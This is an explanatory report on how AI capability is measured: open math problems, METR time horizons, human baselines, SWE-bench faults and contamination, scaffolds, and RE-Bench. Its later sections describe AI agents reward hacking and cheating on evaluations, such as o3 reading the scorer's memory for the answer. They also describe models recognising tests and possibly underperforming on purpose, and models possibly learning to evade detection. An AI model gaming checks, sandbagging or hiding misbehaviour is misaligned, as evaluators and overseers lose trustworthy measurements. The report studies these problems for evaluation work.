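Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other models solved none. At $300 an attempt, that is roughly $10,000 per solution. Astra also disproved the oldest conjecture on the list, which Erdős posed in 1931, but that run cost $405, so it did not count. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five conjectures in all, at a computing cost of over $220,000. Most of the others remained unsolved after two to five attempts each.

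The method can underrate a model, because translating an argument into Lean may take more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem. The proof was 18 pages long in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings. Another team's AI disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. Lean can certify the first two results, but only a person can judge which of them answers Erdős's question.

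Careless statements are common in ordinary papers too. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI models on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers. Some of the counterexamples the models found were suspiciously simple. One conjecture in number theory was false for the trivial group, which has a single element and which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude. A proof checker would accept such a counterexample if the formal statement repeated the oversight. People must also judge whether a proof contains a new idea or repackages an old one, which a proof checker can't help with.

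### Why nobody can time the human side

METR bases its task lengths on the times of people who completed the task, and nobody has solved an open problem. The hours that mathematicians have spent on one without success give only a minimum for how long it would take those mathematicians. Even after a solution is published, evaluators cannot time mathematicians on finding a proof they have already read about.

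The number of years a problem has been open is easy to look up but is a poor measure of its difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and had been forgotten by mathematicians until the Erdős problems website made them popular. These problems stayed open for decades mainly because hardly anyone was working on them, and their solutions were straightforward variations on known techniques.

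The number of people who made a serious attempt is more informative because it measures attention directly. Epoch AI's launch announcement for the *FrontierMath* open problems gives contributors' estimates of this number, which range from 2–4 mathematicians to 50–100. The count doesn't show how long each person worked, and it probably misses people who gave up without telling anyone.

Epoch also asked contributors how long the mathematician best suited to the problem would need, working full time, for an even chance of solving it. The guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Like METR's task lengths, they are measured in human working time, but they are for the best-suited person rather than a typical professional, and nobody has observed that person finishing. The contributors warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

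First Proof offers a rough check on such estimates, because its contributors had solved their problems and could report how long it took. The mathematicians who contributed a problem in computability theory had needed several days, but a referee thought that someone who knew two particular earlier works could solve it in a few hours. Sucharit Sarkar and two co-authors spent two to three hours trying to prove something false, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately, so their time depended mostly on when they changed their minds.

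Human time did not reliably predict which problems would be hard for AI either. Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry took him about two weeks at a third of his working time, or three to four full days, and no system made substantial progress on it. A problem about random heat flow took its three authors four to five weeks, and one system solved it by a method that impressed the referees. Two problems are too few to settle the question, but they are a reason to avoid converting a guess about an open problem into a time horizon. Among these substitutes, the number of serious attempts is the best for ranking problems, but none of them can give a figure in hours.

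### The results of autumn 2026

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a claim about AI's ability in research is incomplete unless it states the expense, the human supervision, the success rate and the quality of the result. Reports of famous successes usually omit most of these details. "Successes are announced and failures are not," Terence Tao said in a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote.

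OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gave more detail than most. It included 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Counting partial progress as success, it succeeded on about 9% of them, with little human guidance beyond the choice of problems. At Epoch's limit of $300 per attempt, one try at each problem would cost $1.2 million, or about $3,200 for each problem with a result, but OpenAI may have spent far more or far less.

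The Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean among mathematicians, reported that about 45% of the papers in the release came with proof code that a computer could check. Readers have to find any mistakes in the rest. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

A success rate also depends heavily on who picks the problems. Models proposed a proof or counterexample for 125 of Jenne and colleagues' 200 random conjectures, and 105 of these answers (about half of all the conjectures) passed a check by another copy of the model. The median attempt cost between 40 cents and two dollars. No expert reviewed these answers, and some exploited careless wording, so the true rate is probably lower. The best model's success rate on Bloom's list of hard and important problems was 3%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of those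 68 conjectures had been resolved by 29 October, many of them by OpenAI's October release. Bloom had fixed the list beforehand, so OpenAI could not have chosen the problems to suit its model.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a different kind of evidence. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. No referee could read that much, but people only had to confirm that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that Lean's kernel accepted the proof. The Lean community certified it the next day, and a 76,000-line version followed on 25 November.

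So the proof is correct, and it shows that an expert working with Claude can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but not that Claude could have done so alone. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which would fit Epoch's "human + AI" label. A single success doesn't give a success rate, and a Lean file doesn't record failed attempts or computing costs. No one can say how many hours of expert work the system replaced, because mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis for 167 years without proving it, and Alpöge and Claude could draw on everything they had published.

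## Timing human experts on software tasks

Nobody can time a mathematician solving a problem that no mathematician has solved, but software evaluators can write tasks that a competent programmer can finish, then hire several programmers and time them. METR's time horizons depend on human times collected this way, although METR relies mostly on estimates for its longest tasks.

### From a task to a recorded time

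A METR task contains written instructions, the files and tools for the work, and a scoring function, a program that grades the result. In the trading-program task, for example, the instructions ask for a version that does everything the original does and runs about 30 times faster.

Some scoring functions return only pass or fail, while others return a score on a scale, such as the speed-up achieved. For scores on a scale, METR has to set a threshold for success. Kwa and colleagues explain that in HCAST, the largest part of METR's suite, the baseliner works towards a target score, and an attempt that falls short counts as a failure. Agents later have to reach the same target.

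The baseliners are contractors. According to METR, most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and those who attempt software tasks have more experience than those who attempt machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The minimum pay of $50 an hour may not have been enough to keep them working on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR gives little weight to how often its baseliners succeeded, on the grounds that they had poor incentives to complete long tasks.

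When nobody attempts or finishes a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take a human, sometimes after consulting an expert. In the original suite, Kwa and colleagues had human times for 148 tasks and used estimates for 21 tasks, all in HCAST.

### Combining several people's times

If several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For *n* people this means multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root.

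If three programmers finish the same task in 1, 3 and 9 hours, METR would record a three-hour task, because it uses the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 9. The ordinary average would be higher, at 4 hours 20 minutes, because the slowest programmer contributes 9 of the 13 hours. In a geometric mean, someone who takes three times as long as usual exactly offsets someone who takes a third as long. That suits working times, which tend to differ by multiples rather than by a fixed number of minutes.

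Now suppose the third programmer gives up after six hours. METR drops that attempt and takes the geometric mean of 1 and 3, which is about 1.7 hours. The recorded length falls by over 40%, although the task is the same and one person in three has now failed at it. An agent that completes the task gets credit for a much shorter one. The dropped attempt is still informative, because that programmer would have needed more than six hours to finish. The geometric mean for all three must therefore be more than 2.6 hours (the cube root of 1 × 3 × 6).

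Of the 558 human attempts that Kwa and colleagues used from the longer tasks, 286 (51%) succeeded. An analysis that METR published in March 2026 lists failed attempts among the things its statistical model should account for but did not yet. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises AI time horizons by 28–47%. METR's usual method leaves these attempts out, which probably makes AI look somewhat weaker than it is.

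The size of the correction should depend on why people stopped. A programmer who runs out of ideas after six hours of work provides good evidence that the task is long, but one who loses interest after 20 minutes provides hardly any. If METR is right about the poor incentives, some of the failures came from lost interest, and treating every failure as a sign of difficulty would correct too much.

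Failed attempts also affect what a 50% time horizon means. If half of the baseliners fail at tasks of a certain length, an agent that succeeds half the time is doing as well as they did. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore argues for comparing agents with people's actual success rates at each task length, despite the imperfect data, instead of using a fixed percentage throughout. The argument is reasonable for judging when AI matches the people METR hired, but weaker for judging when it matches employees, who usually can't abandon a project because it has become tedious.

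ErnestScribbler raises another possible bias. If stronger baseliners attempted the harder tasks, METR's times for those tasks are shorter than a typical baseliner would need, but the published data are not enough to tell whether they did. Unlike the treatment of failures, this bias could also distort the measured speed of AI progress, because the error would grow with task length.

### What the suite contains

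The shortest tasks in the suite are 66 "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and the file names make the answer obvious to any programmer. People succeeded on 236 of 249 attempts at these tasks. The suite includes them so that it can measure old models. GPT-2, from 2019, has a 50% time horizon of two seconds, which a suite that started at one minute could not have measured.

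HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which David Rein and colleagues at METR described in 2025, has 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. People made 563 attempts at them, taking more than 1,500 hours in total. This averages about three attempts per task and a little under three hours per attempt. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of the tasks, along with the seven machine learning research problems in RE-Bench, which they rated at eight hours each.

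In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with a larger version, Time Horizon 1.1.

| | Time a person needs | Original suite, March 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 tasks | 66 tasks |
| HCAST | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 tasks | 157 tasks |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 7 tasks | 5 tasks |
| Whole suite | | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | | 14 tasks | 31 tasks |
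| Tasks of 8 hours or more with a measured human time | | 6 tasks | 5 tasks |

METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept, revising the human time for 26 of them. Most of the removals and changes addressed confusing instructions, mistakes in the scoring function, or tasks that invited reward hacking (exploiting the scoring to get a high score without doing the intended work). It is worrying that a third of the original tasks needed repair, but people often notice an error in a scoring function only after many agents have attempted the task.

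The last two rows of the table matter most for interpreting recent time horizons. METR more than doubled the number of long tasks without adding any measured times for them. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks have a measured time, and the other 26 have only estimates. The best models now complete nearly all of the shorter tasks, so their time horizons depend largely on the results on these 31.

The suite's 228 tasks are also less varied than their number suggests. They belong to about 80 families, each with up to 20 similar tasks. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private to limit contamination. It asks developers not to train on the public tasks, which include all five from RE-Bench.

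### How far off the recorded lengths may be

In a March 2026 analysis, METR tried to quantify the noise in the task lengths. For measured times, it compared how long several people took on the same task. It found that 80% of single attempts fall within about three times the true length, defined as the geometric mean time that a large number of baseliners would produce. For estimates, METR used tasks that were estimated first and timed later. About 80% of the estimates were within four times the true length.

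If a task's true length is six hours, a single baseliner would take between 2 and 18 hours four times in five, and an estimate would usually lie between 1.5 and 24 hours. Adding baseliners narrows the range slowly. With *n* successful attempts, the factor of 3 shrinks to 3 raised to the power 1/√*n*, provided the attempts are independent. Four successes reduce it to about 1.7, which gives a range of roughly 3.5 to 10.4 hours.

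The figure for estimates may overstate their accuracy for the tasks that depend on them most. METR could check an estimate only if somebody later completed the task. Many of the estimated tasks were never completed, and researchers may well misjudge the time for those by more.

Noise also means that the tasks with the longest time estimates tend to be overestimated. Suppose a suite has twenty tasks that all truly take 8 hours, and researchers, estimating each one separately, put some at 3 hours and some at 25. The tasks that appear longest will mainly be the ones they overestimated. METR expects that it has overestimated most of its longest tasks for this reason, which would tend to inflate the time horizons of the strongest models. Dropping failed attempts has the opposite effect, and nobody has established which effect is larger.

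### Newcomers and people who know the code

METR acknowledges that its task lengths are probably too long for a professional doing equivalent work in a familiar setting, because its baseliners are newcomers. Kwa and colleagues also checked which group's times predicted the agents' success in the test on repairs to METR's own code, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times suggested and worse than the maintainers' times suggested, which is a good reason to use newcomers as the standard.

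SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real repairs to open-source programs, includes estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. A one-hour task there may therefore be a good deal harder than a one-hour task in HCAST.

The gap between newcomers and insiders probably also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a newcomer needs three hours to learn a program and then works as fast as the maintainer. A repair that takes the maintainer 15 minutes would take the newcomer 3 hours 15 minutes, or 13 times as long, while a feature that takes the maintainer 40 hours would take the newcomer 43, only 7.5% longer. Kwa and colleagues suspect a similar pattern in SWE-bench Verified, where the estimates may fall furthest short of contractors' times on the easier repairs. So a factor of 5 to 18, measured on fairly small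 repairs, shouldn't be applied to a project of several weeks. Some gap may persist on long projects, though, since a maintainer may remember that the team tried an obvious design two years ago and had to abandon it.

### When a task takes weeks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 is longer than 30 hours, and the best models were already close to that limit in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon literally, partly because the times for long tasks are so often guesses.

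TH2, the task suite for METR's November 2026 update, has tasks of up to 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. Newsroom America notes that METR also added more open-ended tasks, which are harder to time because it is less clear when a baseliner has finished. Kinniment and colleagues paid $200 to $350 an hour for formal baselines but obtained only three for the update, so the lengths of the new tasks are based almost entirely on estimates.

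Doing better would be very expensive. At those rates, one 200-hour attempt costs $40,000 to $70,000. If about half of the attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in the original suite, METR would need around six attempts to get three successful times. If the failed attempts also ran to full length, timing this one task would cost $240,000 to $420,000. All the tasks in the original suite together took 2,529 hours of human work, or about $126,000 at the minimum of $50 an hour. Higher pay may at least mean that fewer people give up.

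An evaluator could split a long project into parts, pay different people to do one part each, and add up the times. That would be cheaper, but the total would leave out much of what makes the project long. Someone doing the whole project may discover during the third part that the first has to be redone, while someone hired only for the third part wouldn't have to discover this or spend time fixing it.

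MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, is another source of very long tasks. Rein (2026) announced the preliminary results in *MirrorCode* in April and said that METR had funded the project and helped develop it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the full launch in June. In each task, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without access to its source code. Epoch AI explains that the new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on tests, some of which the agent never sees. There are 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and compression. Epoch's leaderboard uses the 15 medium and large ones. Agents rebuild each of these in two programming languages, usually Go and Ada, which makes 30 tasks, and they get three runs at each task.

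This design avoids two of the problems with long tasks. Nobody has to write a specification for several weeks of work, because the original program's behaviour is the specification. Grading also takes little effort, since a computer can run both programs on the same input and compare the results. However, the design covers only a narrow kind of work, because the agent never has to decide what the program should do, which takes up much of the time on many real projects.

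The human baseline remains uncertain in MirrorCode. Its best-known example is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and believes that an engineer without AI assistance would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week that is 80 to 680 hours, so the top of the range is 8.5 times the bottom. METR's experience suggests that even this range may be too narrow. If 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length in either direction, a range with 80% coverage for a single estimate would span a factor of 16. Even at the bottom of Epoch's range, though, gotree would take more than twice as long as any task in Time Horizon 1.1.

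Long tasks are also expensive to run with AI, but much less so than with human experts. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that one run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, which would pay a human baseliner for 13 hours at $200 an hour. According to MirrorCode's developers, other software benchmarks often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, even when a person would need weeks to do it.

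The target programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. A model that remembers part of gotree should be compared with an engineer who once studied the source code, and who would need less time than someone starting from nothing. Epoch therefore screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that passed this screen and failed to rebuild others that showed evidence of memorisation, so memory may have raised some scores but does not explain the results by itself.

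## Running AI agents on the same tasks and scoring them

After assigning each task a length, METR measures how often an agent succeeds at it. The score may not reflect the model's ability, since a broken tool supplied by the evaluators can lower it and prior exposure to the answers can raise it.

### Getting a model ready

METR starts by setting up access to the model and learning how it behaves. In the next step, elicitation, staff use a small "dev set" of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They run the agent on the larger "test set", which produces the score, only after elicitation is finished. Adjusting the scaffold on the test set would gradually fit it to those tasks, and the score would overstate how well the agent does on others.

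Too little elicitation has the opposite effect, and evaluators often have little time. The whole process usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. METR had no control over the quality of the elicitation for most of those scores.

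People are most suspicious of the choice of scaffold. METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, while developers have put a lot of work into commercial scaffolds for their own models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If the commercial scaffolds are much better, METR's time horizons are too low. In February, METR (2026) compared the two kinds of scaffold on its current task suite.

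ReAct, the simpler of METR's two scaffolds, is a loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, the other scaffold, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated proposal. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with longer instructions and a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start helper agents to search the code or make plans.

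METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, it recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe, METR's own scaffold, may have been better for GPT-5, though the difference was not statistically significant.

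The run records suggest that the commercial scaffolds didn't help because their makers designed them for a user who checks in on the work, and METR's tasks have no such user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

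This is good but not conclusive evidence for two models from 2025. METR did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had tuned for Codex. The METR researcher who ran the comparison doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, but even a 50% gain would matter. Newer scaffolds also divide the work among more agents. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, scored 88.8 on one benchmark as a single agent and 91.9 in an "ultra mode" that delegates parts of the work to subagents.

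### Budgets, repeated runs and scoring errors

Each run has a limit on time and tokens, and an agent that reaches it before finishing usually fails. In the scaffold comparison, Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million. METR checked whether these limits were high enough by plotting the time horizon it would have measured if it had stopped every run earlier. If the curve levels off before the limit, more tokens would probably add little. For Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the curve was still rising at the limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens and found that the time horizon barely changed.

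A budget that is more than enough for an eight-hour programming task can be too small for a research problem. For example, GPT-6 Astra's disproof of the oldest conjecture in FrontierMath Erdős did not count because the run went over budget. A score on either kind of task is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

METR's six runs per task give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 50% will succeed at most once, or at least five times, in more than a fifth of sets of six runs. Most of this noise averages out over a couple of hundred tasks, but only a few tasks are long enough to test the best models, so the noise affects their results more.

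The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but METR has to restart some of them when the software that runs them breaks down or a task needs repair. Automatic scoring then grades the results, and staff look for wrong grades. In the scaffold comparison, they read the records of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done far worse than METR's own scaffolds. In some of these, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR changed the grades. To find grades that are too high, METR has a model scan every run for signs of cheating, and people review the runs it flags.

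### How a software repair becomes a test

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known software benchmark, shows how much can go wrong with automatic scoring even after careful checking. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Someone reports a fault in a program, called an issue, and a developer submits a repair, usually with tests to confirm that it works. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the repair, and has to write its own repair.

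Two sets of tests check the model's repair. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass after a correct repair, so they catch changes that break something else. The model doesn't see either set, and its repair must pass every test in both to get credit.

Many of the original problems were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests rejected correct repairs. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers checking each problem independently, and kept 500. The annotators also estimated how long each repair would take, choosing among four bands from under 15 minutes to over four hours. They estimated that about nine in ten of the chosen problems would take under an hour, so even a perfect score on SWE-bench Verified would be little evidence of how well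 an agent does work that takes a day. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, used the annotators' time estimates to check its main result on a second set of tasks.

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

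In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One issue is a request for a diagram tool to read a certain kind of label in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a working repair fails if its function has another name. In 26 others, the tests checked for behavior that the issue didn't describe. For example, the developer of a mathematics library fixed three faults at once, and the benchmark tests for all three but describes only one.

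These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, barely above the record. The share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is unknown because OpenAI examined only problems that o3 had trouble with. That selection was also unlikely to include problems with the opposite fault, tests so lax that they accept a bad repair, because those problems would look easy.

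### Answers that models had seen before

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that the setting was probably added around version 4.1 of the software. The model had evidently learned this from the software's public release notes.

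To find out how common such contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the benchmark, with up to 15 rounds for each. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem from a short snippet of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix, including the line numbers, from only the problem's ID.

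The test proves that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. The 31 unexpected successes amount to 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the record score had risen in the previous six months. Some may have been good guesses, but if memory could account for six months of progress, the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing the best models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same.

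OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same kind of questioning revealed fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. However, OpenAI reports results on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, so later models may well have seen more of it. OpenAI's other answer is GDPval, a benchmark in which experts write professional tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the work as a whole. This approach costs much more than running tests.

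METR keeps most of its tasks private, which prevents models from memorising the solutions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that developers could still use the published descriptions of the tasks to train their models on similar ones. This wouldn't be cheating, because the models would really be better at that kind of work, but their time horizons would overstate their ability at other kinds of software work.

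### When an agent games the scoring

Besides recalling memorised answers from training, an agent can look for a way around the task while it is working. METR reported in June 2025 that it was seeing increasingly clear examples of this reward hacking, with agents trying to get impossibly high scores. It has since become common on long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises a study for which METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes agents that hacked the evaluation or cheated in other ways on long tasks. On tasks longer than eight hours in METR's suite, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the automatic scoring had passed, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If 16% of its passing runs were rejected, an agent with an apparent success rate of 50% on these tasks would drop to 42%.

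Metavert's conclusion that reward hacking inflates METR's figures for long tasks is true of the automatic scores. But METR's standard practice is to count detected cheating as failure, so only cheating that reviewers miss can inflate the published time horizons, and nobody knows how much they miss.

Reviewers also have to decide what counts as cheating. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Many cases are obvious, such as an agent that obtains the expected answer, but others depend on how clearly the instructions state what the agent may do. Metavert mentions cases from January 2026 in which agents that aimed for a stated score threshold lost credit although they had followed their instructions correctly. METR believes the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can also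 change how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different time horizons from the same model by phrasing the instructions differently.

Once reviewers have identified which runs involved cheating, an agent's success rate depends on how the evaluator scores those runs. Suppose an agent makes six runs at a twelve-hour task, succeeds honestly in two, fails in two and cheats in two. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if it counts as success, and 50% (two runs of four) if the evaluator leaves the cheating runs out.

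None of the three ways to score these runs is clearly right. Counting them as failures is too harsh if the agent could have done the task without the shortcut. Counting them as successes gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out would be fair if agents cheated at random, but METR found that they routinely overstep or deceive when a task is hard for them, so the remaining runs are probably the ones that were going well.

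The choice made a large difference for two OpenAI models in 2026, GPT-5.4 (figures from Metavert and gentic.news) and GPT-5.6 Sol (figures from METR).

| How cheating runs count | GPT-5.4, 50% time horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol, 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard) | 5.7 hours | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Left out | Not reported | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
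| As successes | 13 hours | Over 270 hours |

Under the standard method, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, and GPT-5.4's is much shorter. If cheating counted as success, GPT-5.4's time horizon would be slightly longer than 12 hours, but the same change might also raise the figure for Opus 4.6.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. Excluding the runs where it cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If reviewers caught all the cheating, the model's time horizon without cheating should be between the values in the first and last rows, which differ by more than a factor of 20. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

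METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgment may well be right, but the time-horizon test contributed very little to it. Agents can also act outside the test, and METR has investigated their behaviour in a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

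### Models that recognise a test

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. A model that recognises a test could instead perform badly on purpose, for instance to avoid restrictions on its release. An evaluator who mistook this for inability would set the upper bound too low.

The evidence that models recognise tests is strong. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the records, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model.

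There is much less evidence about how this awareness affects scores. cheema objects that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of how it changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits also tested conduct rather than ability, so the 43% can't be used to correct a score on a software task. A model might try harder if it detects a test, and failing to detect one can lower its score, as happened when GPT-5 addressed a user who didn't exist.

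The best check so far is to read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how AI reviewers read GPT-5's reasoning, caught many cases of cheating, and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This check works only as long as a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. Clean results may also become harder to trust. METR warned in its report on Sol that if future models misbehave much less in tests, they may have learned to evade detection.

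## Giving experts and AI the same time budget

METR's time-horizon tests measure only whether an agent reaches a set standard. Another design gives people and agents the same number of hours and compares the quality of their results. Evaluators then don't have to leave out anyone's failed attempt, because a poor attempt gets a low score. The tasks need plenty of room for improvement, as with a program that someone can always make a little faster.

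### Eight hours of research engineering

The best-known test of this kind is METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024). It has seven problems, called environments, that resemble the work of an AI research engineer. The strongest agents METR tested at the time used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview.

| Job | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing the result | Running time |
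| Write fast graphics-processor code for a running total | Running time |
| Repair a language model with a scrambled input layer | Prediction error |
| Use small experiments to predict the best design for a larger training run | Quality of the prediction |
| Build a language model without division or exponentials | Prediction error |
| Train GPT-2 to answer questions like a chatbot | Share of answers that a judge model prefers |
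| Get GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in the programming language Rust | Share of problems solved |

These quantities have different units, so METR converts them to a common scale. Each environment comes with a starting solution, which scores 0, and a strong reference solution, which scores 1. Any other result scores (result − start) ÷ (reference − start). For running times, METR applies the formula to their logarithms, so each halving of the time raises the score by the same amount. If the starting script takes 400 seconds and the reference takes 100, a script that takes 200 seconds scores 0.5, and one that takes 50 seconds scores 1.5, since the scale has no upper limit.

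METR recruited 61 experts from its professional network, its job applicants and graduate programmes. They made 71 eight-hour attempts, improving on the starting solution in 82% of them and matching or beating the reference solution in 24%.

With two hours in total per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The experts' 32-hour score is the best of four eight-hour attempts, so it shows the benefit of asking several experts and is weak evidence of what one expert would achieve in 32 hours of work.

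The agents led early because they wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, who needed time to read the code and plan. One o1-preview agent wrote faster GPU code than any of the nine experts who tried the same task. But the agents were poor at building on what they had learned, so extra hours helped them less than they helped the experts.

Those results are two years old, and later models have made RE-Bench scores harder to interpret. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs, including all 21 runs on the fine-tuning script. In the running-total environment, o3 searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it. Five RE-Bench environments are still in METR's time-horizon suite, so they also affect the figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

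### Many short attempts against one long one

An agent can spend eight hours on one attempt, or make sixteen half-hour attempts and submit the best. The agents in RE-Bench did better with many short attempts.

Suppose a half-hour AI run scores 0.2 in 80% of cases, 0.6 in 15% and 1.0 in 5%, for an average of 0.30. An expert averages 0.1 after two hours, spent mostly reading the code. After eight hours, the expert scores either 0.4 or 1.2, with equal probability. The expected scores below assume that the evaluator always keeps the best result.

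| Total time | AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.51 (best of 4 runs) | 0.10 (one expert) |
| 8 hours | 0.81 (best of 16 runs) | 0.80 (one expert) |
| 32 hours | 0.98 (best of 64 runs) | 1.15 (best of 4 experts) |

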